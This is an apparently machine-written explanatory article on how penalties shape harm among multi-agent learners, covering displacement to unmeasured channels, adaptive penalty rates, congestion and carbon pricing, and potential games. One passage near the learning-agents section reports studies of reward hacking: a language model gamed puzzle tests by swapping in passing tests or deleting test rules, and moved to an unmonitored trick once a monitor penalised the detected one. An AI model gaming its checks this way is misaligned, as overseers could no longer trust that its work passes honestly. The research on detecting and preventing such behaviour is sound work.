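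In the aisle contest, all four joint choices lie on one cycle, so the algorithm gives each a value of zero. The agents stop chasing each other, and this doesn't increase the harm, which is 6 for every joint choice. But if one joint choice on such a cycle caused far more harm than the rest, the agents would have no reason to avoid it.

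## When does harm move elsewhere instead of falling?

The charges compared so far all cover the whole harm, however they divide it. In practice, a designer can charge only for harm that somebody measures. Agents can therefore shift from measured harm to unmeasured harm, and they may settle at a higher total harm than before.

Suppose a fleet of agents must split 100 units of activity between channel A, such as the warehouse corridor, and channel B, such as the loading bay. Let x_A and x_B be the amounts in each. Adding a unit to A costs the agent x_A and causes a harm of 1. Adding a unit to B costs the agent 20 + x_B and causes a harm of 2. Agents shift activity to the channel where the next unit costs them less, until the two costs are equal.

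Without a penalty, this happens when x_A = 20 + x_B, which puts 60 units in A and 40 in B. A charge of 20 per unit on A alone changes the condition to x_A + 20 = 20 + x_B, an even split. Charging both channels 20 per unit of harm adds 20 to the cost of A and 40 to the cost of B, so 70 units end up in A:

| Charge | Units in A | Units in B | Harm in A | Harm in B | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
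| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| A only | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Both channels | 70 | 30 | 70 | 60 | 130 |

An engineer with sensors only in channel A would see the charge on A cut harm there from 60 to 50, but miss the rise in total harm to 150. The same engineer would reject the charge on both channels because it raises harm in A to 70. Either charge raises the total private cost of all units from 3,400 to 3,500.

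### Telling displacement from overshoot

Harm can also move between channels because agents overshoot. Suppose the agents shift k units towards the cheaper channel each round for every unit of cost difference. With the charge on A alone, the cost difference is 2(x_A − 50), so the loop gain is 2k. With k = 1, channel A holds 60, 40, 60 and 40 units in successive rounds, and total harm alternates between 140 and 160. With k = 0.25, it holds 60, 55, 52.5 and 51.25, and total harm climbs smoothly towards 150.

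Smaller steps stop the swings, but the displacement remains after the agents stop learning. The average harm is 150 in both cases. Averaging each channel's load over many rounds removes most of the effect of overshoot and leaves the displacement, which here is a drop in channel A's load from 60 units to 50.

Regular swings can also be a way of avoiding a charge. In *The AI Economist* (2020), learning agents in a simulated economy earned income and paid tax over ten periods. They learned to alternate between high and low incomes, because the top tax rates were low enough to make this cheaper than earning a steady amount. They were still doing so after the tax policy had converged. Smaller steps would probably not have stopped them, since alternating was the profitable behaviour. (The later paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that the learned tax policy still improved social welfare despite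 such strategies.)

### The condition for backfiring

Let h_A and h_B be the harm that one more unit causes in each channel. Suppose a charge drives one unit out of A, a share d of it moves to B, and the rest stops altogether. Total harm changes by

d·h_B − h_A.

A partial penalty therefore raises total harm when d·h_B is greater than h_A, that is, when the activity it drives out of A does more harm in B than it did in A. In the example, all the activity moves to B, so d is 1 and each displaced unit adds 1 to total harm. If only 40% of it moved to B, each unit driven out of A would cut total harm by 0.2, a fifth of the fall that the sensors in A record. Harm per unit in B may also rise as activity there increases, in which case a small penalty can reduce total harm while a larger one raises it.

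In climate economics, the leakage rate is the rise elsewhere divided by the fall at home. It is 200% in the example, and a policy backfires when the rate exceeds 100%. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* describes backfiring as the worst case, but adds that a policy with a 95% leakage rate would also have little appeal to policymakers.

The agents in the example still have a common function to improve, but it contains only the charged harm, C. Let R be their total task reward minus their private costs. Let a be the joint choice that maximises R − λC, and b the one that maximises R − μC at a higher penalty rate μ. Each is the best choice at its own rate, so

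R(a) − λC(a) ≥ R(b) − λC(b) and R(b) − μC(b) ≥ R(a) − μC(a).

Adding the two inequalities gives (μ − λ)(C(a) − C(b)) ≥ 0. Raising the penalty rate therefore never increases the charged harm at the best equilibrium, but it can increase uncharged harm. In the example, a charge of p on channel A alone produces a total harm of 140 + p/2, so total harm rises with the charge until channel A is empty.

### Charging less on purpose

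Road economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1960s, with a toll road running beside a road that nobody can toll. They call the best toll under that restriction "second-best". The same reasoning gives the best charge on channel A when channel B has to stay free. If the designer values harm at λ per unit, driving one unit out of A saves λh_A there and costs λd·h_B in channel B. The charge should equal the net saving:

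λ(h_A − d·h_B).

With λ = 20, the full charge of 20 is best only if none of the activity moves to B. If 40% of it moves, the best charge is 4. If all of it moves, the best charge is −20, a payment for using channel A. That payment produces the same 70/30 split as charging both channels, because only the difference between the two charges affects the split when total activity is fixed.

The share d depends on how quickly channel B's private cost rises and how readily agents give up activity. Suppose that cost rises by c with each extra unit, and the value of the least valuable remaining activity rises by s with each unit that agents give up. Then d = s/(s + c). If s and c are equal, half the activity moves, and in the example the best charge on A alone is zero.

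*Second-best congestion pricing* (1996) simulated two roads to analyse how demand and costs affect the efficiency of tolling only one. It also examined whether the cost of collecting tolls could make tolling one road better overall than tolling both. *Economic efficiency of second-best congestion pricing schemes in urban highway systems* (1999) simulated two routes in a peak and a pre-peak period, and found that a second-best toll works but is less efficient than pricing the whole system.

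### What happens beside real tolls

In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. Of the economists surveyed beforehand, 90% agreed that this would substantially reduce congestion inside the zone, but most were unsure about the roads just outside it. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted combination of five other American cities. Speeds inside the zone rose by 15% relative to that comparison. The revised version, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2025), puts the increase at 11%.

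Speeds outside the zone rose too. In the earlier version, they rose by 16% on roads where at least 80% of the cars had been heading for the zone, and by 4% on roads where at most 20% had. A driver who cancels a trip into Manhattan frees space on the roads leading there as well as inside the zone. d is negative for those roads because uncharged traffic falls along with charged traffic.

The Bronx may be an exception. Cook and colleagues estimated that average speeds on its roads fell by 2.5%, but Regional Plan Association's *New congestion pricing research shows fewer traffic jams and delays* reports that traffic delays there fell by 10%. Speed and delay are different measures, so we can't tell from these results whether traffic there improved or worsened overall.

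Drivers might also have parked just outside the zone and finished their journeys by subway. *Study finds no parking surge from New York congestion pricing* (Thorpe, 2026) reports that the city's transport department checked 4,319 block faces before and after the toll began. Smart Cities Dive reports that parking occupancy rose by five percentage points next to the zone and near stations outside it, but the department found no noticeable increase in park-and-ride trips.

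Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether pricing some roads pushes traffic onto free ones. Cook and colleagues cite research showing that London's congestion charge reduced traffic on free roads leading into the centre, while Milan's increased it on radial roads that drivers could use instead of going downtown. They also cite studies suggesting that priced motorway lanes can worsen congestion in the free lanes beside them. The effect seems to depend on whether drivers use the free road together with the priced one or instead of it.

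### Emissions outside a carbon price

Carbon prices cover some countries and industries but not others, so production can move to places where emissions are free. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes in which firms trade emission permits. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage rates ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. At the mean rate, increases elsewhere offset about a quarter of the emissions cut where the carbon price applies, so total emissions still fall.

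Studies of what firms actually did have found that less trade moves. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. They found a significant shift of investment away from regulated areas and a small increase in coal-fired power generation outside regulated parts of the United States. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, which covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, estimates a median leakage rate of about 3% and a mean of 14%. Small open economies and sectors such as basic metals have much higher rates.

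Low leakage in the past does not guarantee low leakage under a stricter policy. The German environment agency's *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) attributes the limited evidence of leakage partly to low carbon prices and to the protections governments gave exposed industries. Low prices are probably not the whole explanation, though, because Chen and colleagues note that China's pilot schemes shifted investment at an average price of only $5 a tonne.

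Displacement can also be complete. If a group of countries shares a fixed cap on emissions, a national policy that cuts emissions under the cap frees permits for use elsewhere. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) puts the long-run leakage rate in that case at 100%. Chen and colleagues cite a leakage estimate of 42% for one American electricity scheme, but the rate might exceed 100% after counting extra coal exports and gas production, which would mean that the scheme raised total emissions.

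### Learning agents and uncharged harm

Few experiments with many learning agents measure the harm that the penalty leaves out. One of the closest is *MARL-iDR* (van Tilburg, Siebert and Cremer, 2023), which simulated 25 households using real electricity data. A learning agent in each household decided how much consumption to cut or delay, and another learning agent set the payment for cutting it. All the agents trained at the same time.

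On one July day, the payments stopped shortly after 19:00, and delayed appliances and car charging started. Demand reached a new peak of 90.7 kilowatts, above the target but below the original peak of 102.7. The agent setting the payments could not detect whether the main peak had already passed, so it offered no payments to prevent another. Over the whole month, consumption above the target still fell from 35.79 to 3.93 kilowatt-hours a day, so most of the excess disappeared instead of moving.

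In *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026), a learned payment scheme that accounted for total load cut the peak by about 36%, from 11.89 to 7.60 kilowatts, with no significant new peak afterwards. That result covers only three households on a representative day. In a road traffic simulation from *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025), learning vehicles were penalized only for delays to their own group, and total travel time barely changed.

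The clearest example of harm shifting to an unpenalised kind comes from training a single language model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing a short program and its test. The model could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, removing a rule from the test, or swapping in an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the first of these. When the researchers penalised that trick, the model stopped using it but then removed a rule from the test in about 26% of its answers, up from 1.6% before this training. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty.

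In the same kind of task, *Countdown-Code* (2026) used information about the true result to detect cheating and penalized the model whenever it found any. The model's genuine performance recovered and kept improving. The contrast suggests that gaps in the penalty's coverage caused the shift, though the two experiments used different models. Neither experiment shows how a group would behave, because a single model has no other agents to crowd it out of an unpenalized activity.

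### Widening the charge, or checking the total

The most direct remedy is to extend the penalty to more of the harm. In the models Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of global emissions lowers the leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. Policies such as carbon charges on imports lower it by about 9 points but do not eliminate it. A warehouse designer could add sensors to the loading bay, but robots might then find a third route.

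*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that hand-written lists of what an agent should not do are usually incomplete, and that more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps. A designer can extend the list during training, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) do in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Every five training steps, a second language model checks a sample of the trained model's replies for undesirable habits and may add one penalty. In a counselling task, replies from a model trained this way showed fewer than two such habits on average, compared with more than four without the penalties. But the method can find a habit only after it has spread, and the list tends to grow because some habits persist.

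A lower partial charge avoids having to charge everywhere, but the designer still has to know d and h_B. This is feasible if inspectors can sample the harm in channel B, even if they cannot trace it to individual agents. If nobody measures channel B, the designer cannot tell whether the right charge on A is 20, 4 or a payment.

To check whether total harm has fallen, it must also be measured in places where no agent is charged for it. New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* describes how the city expanded its air monitoring to neighbourhoods where officials had warned that truck traffic might increase. Even good measurements must be compared with a credible estimate of what would have happened without the charge. Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality, while a study described by Harvey (2025), in *Congestion pricing is working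 in New York City*, found that pollution fell across all five boroughs. Measuring the total harm caused by many learning agents is harder still, and *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier research listed it as an open problem.

An audit is also less reliable if agents learn to satisfy it. Ward and colleagues therefore kept their monitor out of the reward. They added two sets of neurons to the model, let answers the monitor flagged as cheating change only one set, and deleted that set after training. Cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, including kinds the monitor could not detect. A simpler precaution for a fleet of robots is to keep some measurements of harm out of the penalty and use them only to check the result.

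## What happens when the penalty rate is adjusted while agents learn?

So far, the designer has set λ once and kept it fixed. In the running example, the total settles at v/λ, so choosing λ to reach a target total requires knowing v, the value of a unit of activity. A designer who wants a total of 10 and believes that v is 10 will set λ to 1. If v is actually 20, the total settles at 20 and the harm at 200 instead of 50. Many designers know how much harm they can accept but not which rate will produce it, so they let the rate adjust.

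The usual rule raises the rate when harm exceeds a cap and lowers it when harm is below the cap:

λ_next = λ + h(H − cap),

with λ never falling below zero. The number h sets how strongly the rate responds. Mathematicians call a rate set in this way a Lagrange multiplier, and Zheng and colleagues' robots train with one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation". The rate can come to rest only if harm is exactly at the cap, or if harm is below the cap and the rate is already zero. Often it does not come to rest at all.

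### How the rate and the total chase each other

Suppose each unit of activity does one unit of harm, so H = S, and always earns v = 10. The cap is 10. In each round, N agents with step size η change the total by k(v − λ), where k = ηN. Let e be the error in the total, S − 10, and m the error in the rate, λ − 10. If the agents and the designer update simultaneously,

e_next = e − km and m_next = m + he.

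If both moved continuously, he² + km² would stay constant, and the pair would circle the equilibrium forever. In separate rounds, each update follows a straight line that leaves the circle and ends a little outside it. The eigenvalues, which describe how one round stretches and rotates the pair of errors, are 1 ± i√(kh). Their magnitude is √(1 + kh), which is always above 1, so the swings grow however small k and h are. With k = h = 1:

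| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 11 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| Rate | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

In round 2, the total is back at the cap, but the rate is at its peak, so the agents keep cutting back. In round 6, the total is at the cap again, but the rate is only 2, so the agents quickly increase their activity. After eight rounds, the error in the total has grown from 1 to 16.

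Adjusting the penalty rate more slowly delays the growing swings but does not prevent them. With h = 0.01, a full cycle takes about 63 rounds, and the swings grow by about 37% per cycle. If the designer waits for the agents' new total before changing the rate, the swings stop growing but don't shrink. With k = h = 1, the total then repeats 11, 11, 10, 9, 9, 10 indefinitely.

A cap of zero avoids the circling, but the penalty rate then keeps rising until the agents largely ignore their tasks. As *ReLOAD* (2023) points out, harm cannot fall below zero, so nothing ever brings the rate down.

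### Damping the swings

The example above is unusually unstable because the agents never run out of worthwhile things to do. Suppose instead that the value of one more unit falls by c for each unit that the total rises, and is still 10 at the cap. The agents then have a reason to hold back when the total is high, even before the rate changes:

e_next = (1 − kc)e − km.

The swings now change by a factor of √(1 − kc + kh) per round. They die out if h is below c, provided kc, the loop gain the agents would have at a fixed rate, is below 2. With k = 1, c = 0.5 and h = 0.1, they shrink by about 23% per round.

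The penalty rate must change more slowly when the fleet is larger. Suppose the value of a robot's next unit falls by b for each unit of its own activity, and N robots share the work equally. Then c is b/N, because a one-unit rise in the total adds only 1/N of a unit to each robot's activity. Doubling the fleet therefore halves the largest h at which the group settles.

Harm that rises more and more steeply also damps the swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) writes the continuous dynamics as an oscillator whose damping comes from the curvature of the agent's own objective plus the penalty rate λ times the curvature of the harm.

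A designer can also add damping directly. Stooke and colleagues note that the usual rule is what engineers call integral control, because it reacts only to accumulated excess harm. They add a surcharge proportional to the current excess, so it is zero when harm is at the cap. In the example, a surcharge of 1.5 per unit of excess has the same effect as setting c to 1.5. With k = h = 1, the total goes from 11 to 9.5, 9.25, 9.9 and 10.3, and the swings keep shrinking. Too large a surcharge makes the agents overshoot, just as too large a fixed penalty does.

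Stooke and colleagues tested this on single simulated robots that earned rewards for reaching goals and incurred costs for touching hazards. Under the usual rule, costs oscillated or overshot and were slow to settle in most of the environments. A proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high. Raising h alone also made the swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but rewards fell because the rate kept jumping between extremes.

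Adjusting the penalty rate faster produced smaller swings, probably because harm had less time to build up. In the circling model, he² + km² stays constant, so if a group starts at the cap with a penalty rate of zero, its harm rises to 10√(k/h) above the cap before it turns back. That is 10 units when h equals k, and 100 units when h is a hundredth of k.

### A rate that never stops rising

An adjustable rate can also push a stable group past its stability limit, because the loop gain ηλN rises with λ. With harm again equal to S²/2 and 25 agents with v = 10 and η = 0.1, capping harm at 50 requires a rate of 1, which gives a loop gain of 2.5. In this example, the rate starts at 0.5, where the total settles at 20, and h is 0.001.

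At first the rule works well, as the rate rises and the total falls towards 10. But once the rate passes 0.8, the loop gain is above 2 and small swings grow. By round 24 all the agents stop at the same time, and the group enters the same stop-and-start cycle as at a fixed rate of 1. The mean harm is then about three times the cap, so the rate keeps rising by about 0.1 per round indefinitely. The increases don't help, because an empty corridor carries no marginal penalty at any rate, so all 25 agents come back together.

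Stooke and colleagues guard against oversized steps by dividing the agent's whole objective by 1 + λ, which leaves the agent's best choice at any given rate unchanged. Here, when the rate is 1, this lowers the loop gain to 1.25, and the group settles at the cap. It would not be enough if the cap required a rate above 4, because even the reduced gain would then exceed 2.

### A slow price based on current harm

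A cap is a blunt target. A designer who knows how to weigh harm against task reward, but not what the tasks are worth to the agents, may prefer to aim for the best overall outcome. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, propose giving each agent i its own price p_i per unit of activity and updating it by

p_i,next = (1 − β)p_i + βe_i.

Here e_i is agent i's externality, the cost to society of one more unit of its activity minus the cost to the agent itself. Society's cost includes the agent's own, so if task rewards are independent, the agent's private costs cancel out, leaving the marginal harm times the designer's weight on harm. The designer can therefore compute the price without knowing any agent's task reward. Sandholm's price schemes charge the current externality immediately, whereas this price moves only a fraction β of the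 way towards it.

If the price stops changing, it must equal the externality. Each agent then balances its benefit against the full social cost of its activity, so no small change by any agent would lower the total cost. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that the total cost is strictly convex, so the only such point is the outcome with the lowest total cost. The argument does not require the game to have a potential function.

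Many earlier methods adjust prices by following the slope of the social cost at the agents' equilibrium, and these can get stuck. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two identical roads, each with a delay equal to its share of the traffic. If the tolls differ by more than 1, all the drivers take the road with the lower toll, and a small change in either toll doesn't change anyone's choice. The slope is zero, so the tolls don't change, even though the total delay is twice the minimum. The externality rule lowers the toll on the empty road towards 0 and raises the toll on the full road towards 1, and eventually brings both to ½.

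Maheshwari and colleagues' convergence proof relies on the price adjusting more slowly than the agents learn. The agents' step size γ and the price's step size β both shrink over time, slowly enough that neither process stalls, but β shrinks faster, so the ratio β/γ approaches zero. For example, γ could be 1/n^0.6 in round n and β could be 1/n. The price's step is then about 16% of the agents' step in round 100 and 2.5% in round 10,000. Eventually, the agents face a nearly constant price, and the designer responds to agents whose behavior has nearly settled.

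The proof also holds only if the agents' learning rule reaches equilibrium at any fixed penalty rate. Agents whose activity always earns v don't meet this condition, because they expand without limit at any rate below v and stop at any rate above it. Maheshwari and colleagues rely on the existing literature on learning in games for this condition.

A last requirement is that the designer not change the penalty rate too much at once, even if the agents have time to settle between changes. Suppose ten agents each value their next unit of activity at 2 − x_i, where x_i is the agent's activity level, and the designer weights the harm, S²/2, by 0.1, where S is total activity. The best outcome has every agent at level 1, with a penalty rate of 1. At a rate p, each agent settles at 2 − p, and its externality is also 2 − p. If the designer waits for the agents to settle and then sets the rate equal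 to the externality, the rate goes 0, 2, 0, 2, and the agents alternate between level 2 and no activity. Moving the rate only halfway to the externality takes it from 0 to 1 in a single step.

The theory's guarantees depend on the game. In the aggregative games that Maheshwari and colleagues study, an agent's cost depends on its own level and on a weighted sum of its neighbours' levels. The prices reach the optimum from any starting point if the agents' effects on each other are symmetric and do not outweigh their own rising costs, and if the learning rule also behaves well at very large values. For traffic on a general road network, convergence is guaranteed only if the tolls start near their optimal values, the steps are small enough, and every route that is among the cheapest at the optimum carries some traffic. A warehouse with several corridors is closer to the traffic case, so the proof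 does not cover it if the initial charges are far from optimal.

### Tolls set from current traffic or in advance

A designer could avoid this feedback by fixing the charges in advance at the marginal harm in the best outcome, as in older proposals going back to Pigou. *Dynamic system optimal traffic assignment with atomic users* (Satsukawa, Wada and Watling, 2021) compares these fixed tolls with tolls recalculated from each day's traffic. The model follows individual cars through queues. Each day, one randomly chosen driver reconsiders their route, and everyone else repeats the previous day's choice.

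As with Sandholm's tolls, any switch that benefits a driver under the current-traffic toll also reduces total travel time. Under fixed tolls, however, a driver may gain from a switch that makes traffic worse overall. In networks with a single origin and one bottleneck per route, fixed tolls still make the target state the only equilibrium, and drivers who improve their routes one at a time reach it. But drivers are delayed only by earlier drivers, so the late ones may have to keep changing routes until the early ones have settled.

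In simulations where drivers occasionally chose a worse route by mistake, fixed tolls brought traffic close to the target fairly quickly, but traffic then repeatedly got worse again. With current tolls, total travel time fell almost steadily. Satsukawa and colleagues then started both systems at an efficient equilibrium and ran each 500 times per setting. Under fixed tolls, travel times generally varied more, and the average was consistently above the starting level. A larger network with 4,000 drivers showed the same pattern.

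Fixed tolls also preserve the designer's mistakes. If the target is only a local optimum, fixed tolls stabilise it. Drivers' occasional errors then no longer help the group find something better, as they can when tolls adjust to current traffic.

This evidence favours current tolls only when agents revise one at a time. If they revise together, a toll that rises with traffic strengthens everyone's reaction. In Chotibut and colleagues' two-route model, if the costs are the drivers' own delays and traffic splits evenly, a current toll doubles both costs. This halves the number of drivers the routes can handle, while fixed tolls leave that number unchanged. A designer who switches to current tolls should probably also reduce the agents' step size.

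### When the designer sees only totals

Current tolls can require more information than a designer has. If drivers value their time differently, the harm from one more car depends on who else is on the road, but a traffic counter records only the number of cars. Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, assumes the planner knows how the value of time varies across the population but cannot tell who chose which road. The planner works out the best outcome in advance, assumes each road already has the mix of drivers it would have in that outcome, and multiplies the implied harm by the observed traffic.

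In Fujishima's main example, there are two identical roads, and half the drivers value an hour three times as highly as the other half. At the best outcome, 5/12 of all drivers, all from the high-value group, use the quieter road, and the other 7/12 use the busier one. The toll is 1.5 times the traffic on the quieter road and about 0.64 times the traffic on the busier one, regardless of who is driving there. These tolls are wrong at first but become correct as the drivers sort themselves between the roads. Fujishima proves that this happens under the replicator dynamic for two groups and two separate roads, from any starting point where both roads have some drivers from each group.

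More information does not necessarily help. If the planner could see every driver's type and charged the true current externality, an even mix on both roads would also be an equilibrium, with total costs about 4% above the minimum. This failure is fairly mild because the even mix is a saddle point. Only a thin set of starting points leads to it, and a small disturbance would move drivers away. The paper is an early draft, and its proof does not cover larger networks or simultaneous updates in separate rounds.

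### Tolls that build up and fade

Two-timescale proofs make the price slow so that agents can treat it as constant. Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications*, do without this separation for some tolls that have dynamics of their own. In their example, drivers choose among three routes, and the middle route is a shortcut that makes everyone slower on average. The toll τ on the shortcut builds up with its share of the traffic, x_2, and fades at rate μ:

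dτ/dt = x_2 − μτ.

Without the toll, half the drivers take the shortcut and the average journey cost is 8.5. If nobody took the shortcut, the average would be 8. When μ is 0.01, the toll settles at 100 times the shortcut's share of the traffic, and only about 1% of drivers still take the shortcut. Hankins and colleagues prove that the system converges to equilibrium for a broad class of continuous learning rules, provided that delays never fall as traffic rises. The proof holds for any positive μ, so the toll need not adjust more slowly than the drivers do. When some drivers also jump towards their best replies, the theorem guarantees less, although the paper's simulations still converged.

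Without fading (μ = 0), the toll would be a Lagrange multiplier for a cap of zero on shortcut traffic, and it could only rise. Fading lets the toll fall as soon as traffic does, but a little traffic stays on the shortcut, because without any traffic the toll would fade away. The proof uses continuous time, so it does not rule out overshoot when updates happen in separate rounds.

### How fast the rate can move

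In the earlier example with diminishing benefits, the group settles without swinging at all if

h ≤ kc²/4.

With k = 1 and c = 0.5, the largest such h is 0.0625. If the agents learn twice as fast, it doubles to 0.125. Faster learning therefore allows a larger h, as long as the agents' own loop gain, kc, stays well below 2.

When the penalty rate adjusts slowly, it stays too low for longer. It rises by h for each unit of excess harm in each round, so raising it from 0 to 10 takes a total excess of 10/h, after subtracting any shortfall in rounds when harm is below the cap. That is 160 units at h = 0.0625 and 80 at 0.125, whatever learning rule the agents use. Stooke and colleagues make a similar point about proofs that require the penalty multiplier to change slowly, since an agent may break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect. A better starting rate helps as much as faster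 adjustment. Starting at 8 instead of 0 cuts the excess at h = 0.0625 from 160 units to 32.

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, found the same trade-off in simulations. Their rule keeps raising an agent's price as long as more of its activity would increase the social cost, and it does not use the agents' private costs. They proved that the prices reach the optimum if they move slowly enough relative to the agents and stay within a range the designer knows is safe. In a two-agent test, prices that slowed too little relative to the agents were biased because the designer was responding to agents that had not yet settled, while prices that slowed more made less progress in the time available.

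Ever-smaller steps also make the price slow to respond to change. With β = 1/n, the price in Maheshwari and colleagues' scheme is a plain average of all past externalities. If the fleet doubles in size after 10,000 rounds, the price needs about another 10,000 to move halfway to any new level of the externality. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, defended changing prices slowly, partly because frequent changes could destabilise a system and discourage people from taking part. The second concern hardly applies to a fleet of robots with one owner. The owner could keep β constant and choose it to suit the robots' learning speed.

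A designer can also predict the agents' responses instead of waiting for them. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) estimates agents' unknown preferences from their noisy responses and adjusts the incentives in the same loop, without a separate slow timescale. The designer must still know the general form of those preferences, which are quadratic in that paper.

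## Do the guarantees hold when actions change the state of the world?

In the running example, every round starts afresh, so the harm falls as soon as the robots cut their activity. Much real harm lasts longer. A shelf left in a corridor is in the way until someone moves it, and pollution can take years to clear. When harm lasts, an agent's action today affects the harm that all the agents are penalized for later, and sometimes the other agents' tasks too.

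### Harm that lasts

Suppose that a share ρ of the pollution in the air remains from one round to the next, and that the current round's emissions join it:

Z_next = ρZ + S.

Here Z is the pollution and S is the agents' total activity. A shared harm penalty based on current pollution lowers every agent's payoff. An agent that cared only about the current round would ignore this penalty because it can't change the pollution already in the air. The penalty therefore influences only agents that look ahead. Models usually represent looking ahead with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives a payoff t rounds ahead a weight of γ^t. If γ and ρ are both 0.9, one extra unit of emissions adds about 4.7 units of discounted pollution, all of it in later rounds.

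Lasting harm also makes overshoot easier. Suppose the agents don't look ahead but simply react to the current pollution, each changing its level by η(v − λZ) per round. With N agents, the errors s in total activity and z in pollution follow

s_next = s − ηλN·z and z_next = s + ρz.

Unless ηλN is very small, both errors oscillate, and the size of the oscillations is multiplied by √(ρ + ηλN) each round. The group therefore settles only if ηλN is below 1 − ρ. If no pollution remains from one round to the next (ρ = 0), the limit is 1, as for any penalty that arrives one round late. If 90% remains (ρ = 0.9), the limit is 0.1. A group with ηλN = 1 reached equilibrium in one round when harm was immediate, but with 90% of the pollution remaining, its oscillations would grow by 38% per round.

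Theorists model such situations as Markov games. The state contains whatever still matters from the past, such as the pollution level or the positions of the shelves. In each round, the agents observe the state and act. The state and their joint action determine the probability of each possible next state. Agent i's policy π_i gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's value V_i is the expected discounted sum of its payoffs when all agents follow the joint policy π.

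### A potential for whole policies

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, carried the idea of a potential over to this setting. A Markov potential game has a function Φ_s for every starting state s such that, whenever agent i switches from π_i to π_i′ and the others keep their policies,

V_i,s(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i,s(π_i, π_−i) = Φ_s(π_i′, π_−i) − Φ_s(π_i, π_−i).

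This is the definition for one-shot games, with policies in place of actions and long-run values in place of payoffs. Leonardos and colleagues also proved that a game has such a potential exactly when each agent's value is a function shared by all agents plus a term that the agent's own policy cannot affect.

A shared harm penalty can pass this test. Let T_i(π_i) be agent i's expected discounted task reward, and suppose it depends only on that agent's own policy. Let H(π) be the expected discounted harm. Agent i's value is then T_i(π_i) − λH(π). Take

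Φ(π) = Σ_j T_j(π_j) − λH(π).

Agent i's value equals Φ(π) minus the other agents' task values, which agent i cannot affect, so Φ is an exact potential. This holds even if the harm accumulates, persists or jumps at a threshold, as long as it never affects any agent's task.

Robots that plan alone, as in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's model, can meet this condition. Each robot's location and load must change only through its own actions, and its policy must depend only on that location and load. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies a closely related case with "decoupled dynamics", in which agents also cannot see the full state.

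### When one robot affects another's task

Suppose a loading robot can leave a shelf in the corridor overnight, which earns it 1, or put the shelf away, which earns it nothing. The next morning, a delivery robot earns 3 if it takes the detour, 5 if it uses an empty corridor and 2 if it uses a corridor with a shelf in it. If the delivery robot uses the corridor, leaving the shelf there raises the loading robot's payoff by 1 but lowers the sum of the task rewards by 2, so the sum is no longer a potential.

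No other function works as an exact potential either, as Monderer and Shapley's loop test shows. The loop starts with the shelf put away and the delivery robot on the detour. The loading robot leaves the shelf out and gains 1, and the delivery robot moves to the corridor and loses 1. The loading robot then puts the shelf away and loses 1, and the delivery robot returns to the detour and loses 2. The changes sum to −3, but an exact potential requires them to sum to zero.

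A potential can disappear even when no robot gets in another's way. Suppose the delivery robot now earns 5 in the corridor whether or not a shelf is there, but the robot and the shelf together block the corridor for people. That causes a harm of 4, for which both robots pay. If the delivery robot must choose its route blindly, each task reward depends only on the robot's own policy, and the potential exists. But suppose it can also look first and take the detour when it sees a shelf:

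| | Delivery robot always uses the corridor | Delivery robot looks first |
|---|---|---|
| **Loading robot leaves the shelf** | Loading: −3, delivery: 1 | Loading: 1, delivery: 3 |
| **Loading robot puts the shelf away** | Loading: 0, delivery: 5 | Loading: 0, delivery: 5 |

Clockwise from the bottom left of the table, the changes are −3, +2, −1 and 0, which sum to −2. Looking makes the delivery robot's task reward depend on the loading robot's policy. The loading robot can then gain 1 by leaving the shelf out, while the delivery robot loses 2 on the detour. The shared penalty doesn't discourage this, because there is no harm to penalize.

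This probably rules out an exact potential in many real warehouses, since robots need to react to traffic to work well. But the robots won't necessarily cycle. In this example, they can settle at the top right because neither robot gains by moving away from it.

### A potential in every state but none overall

A game can have a potential in every state without having one as a whole. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two agents and two states. One state gives agent 1 a reward of 2 per round and agent 2 nothing, while the other gives agent 2 a reward of 2 and agent 1 nothing. The agents' actions don't affect these rewards, so each state on its own has a trivial, constant potential.

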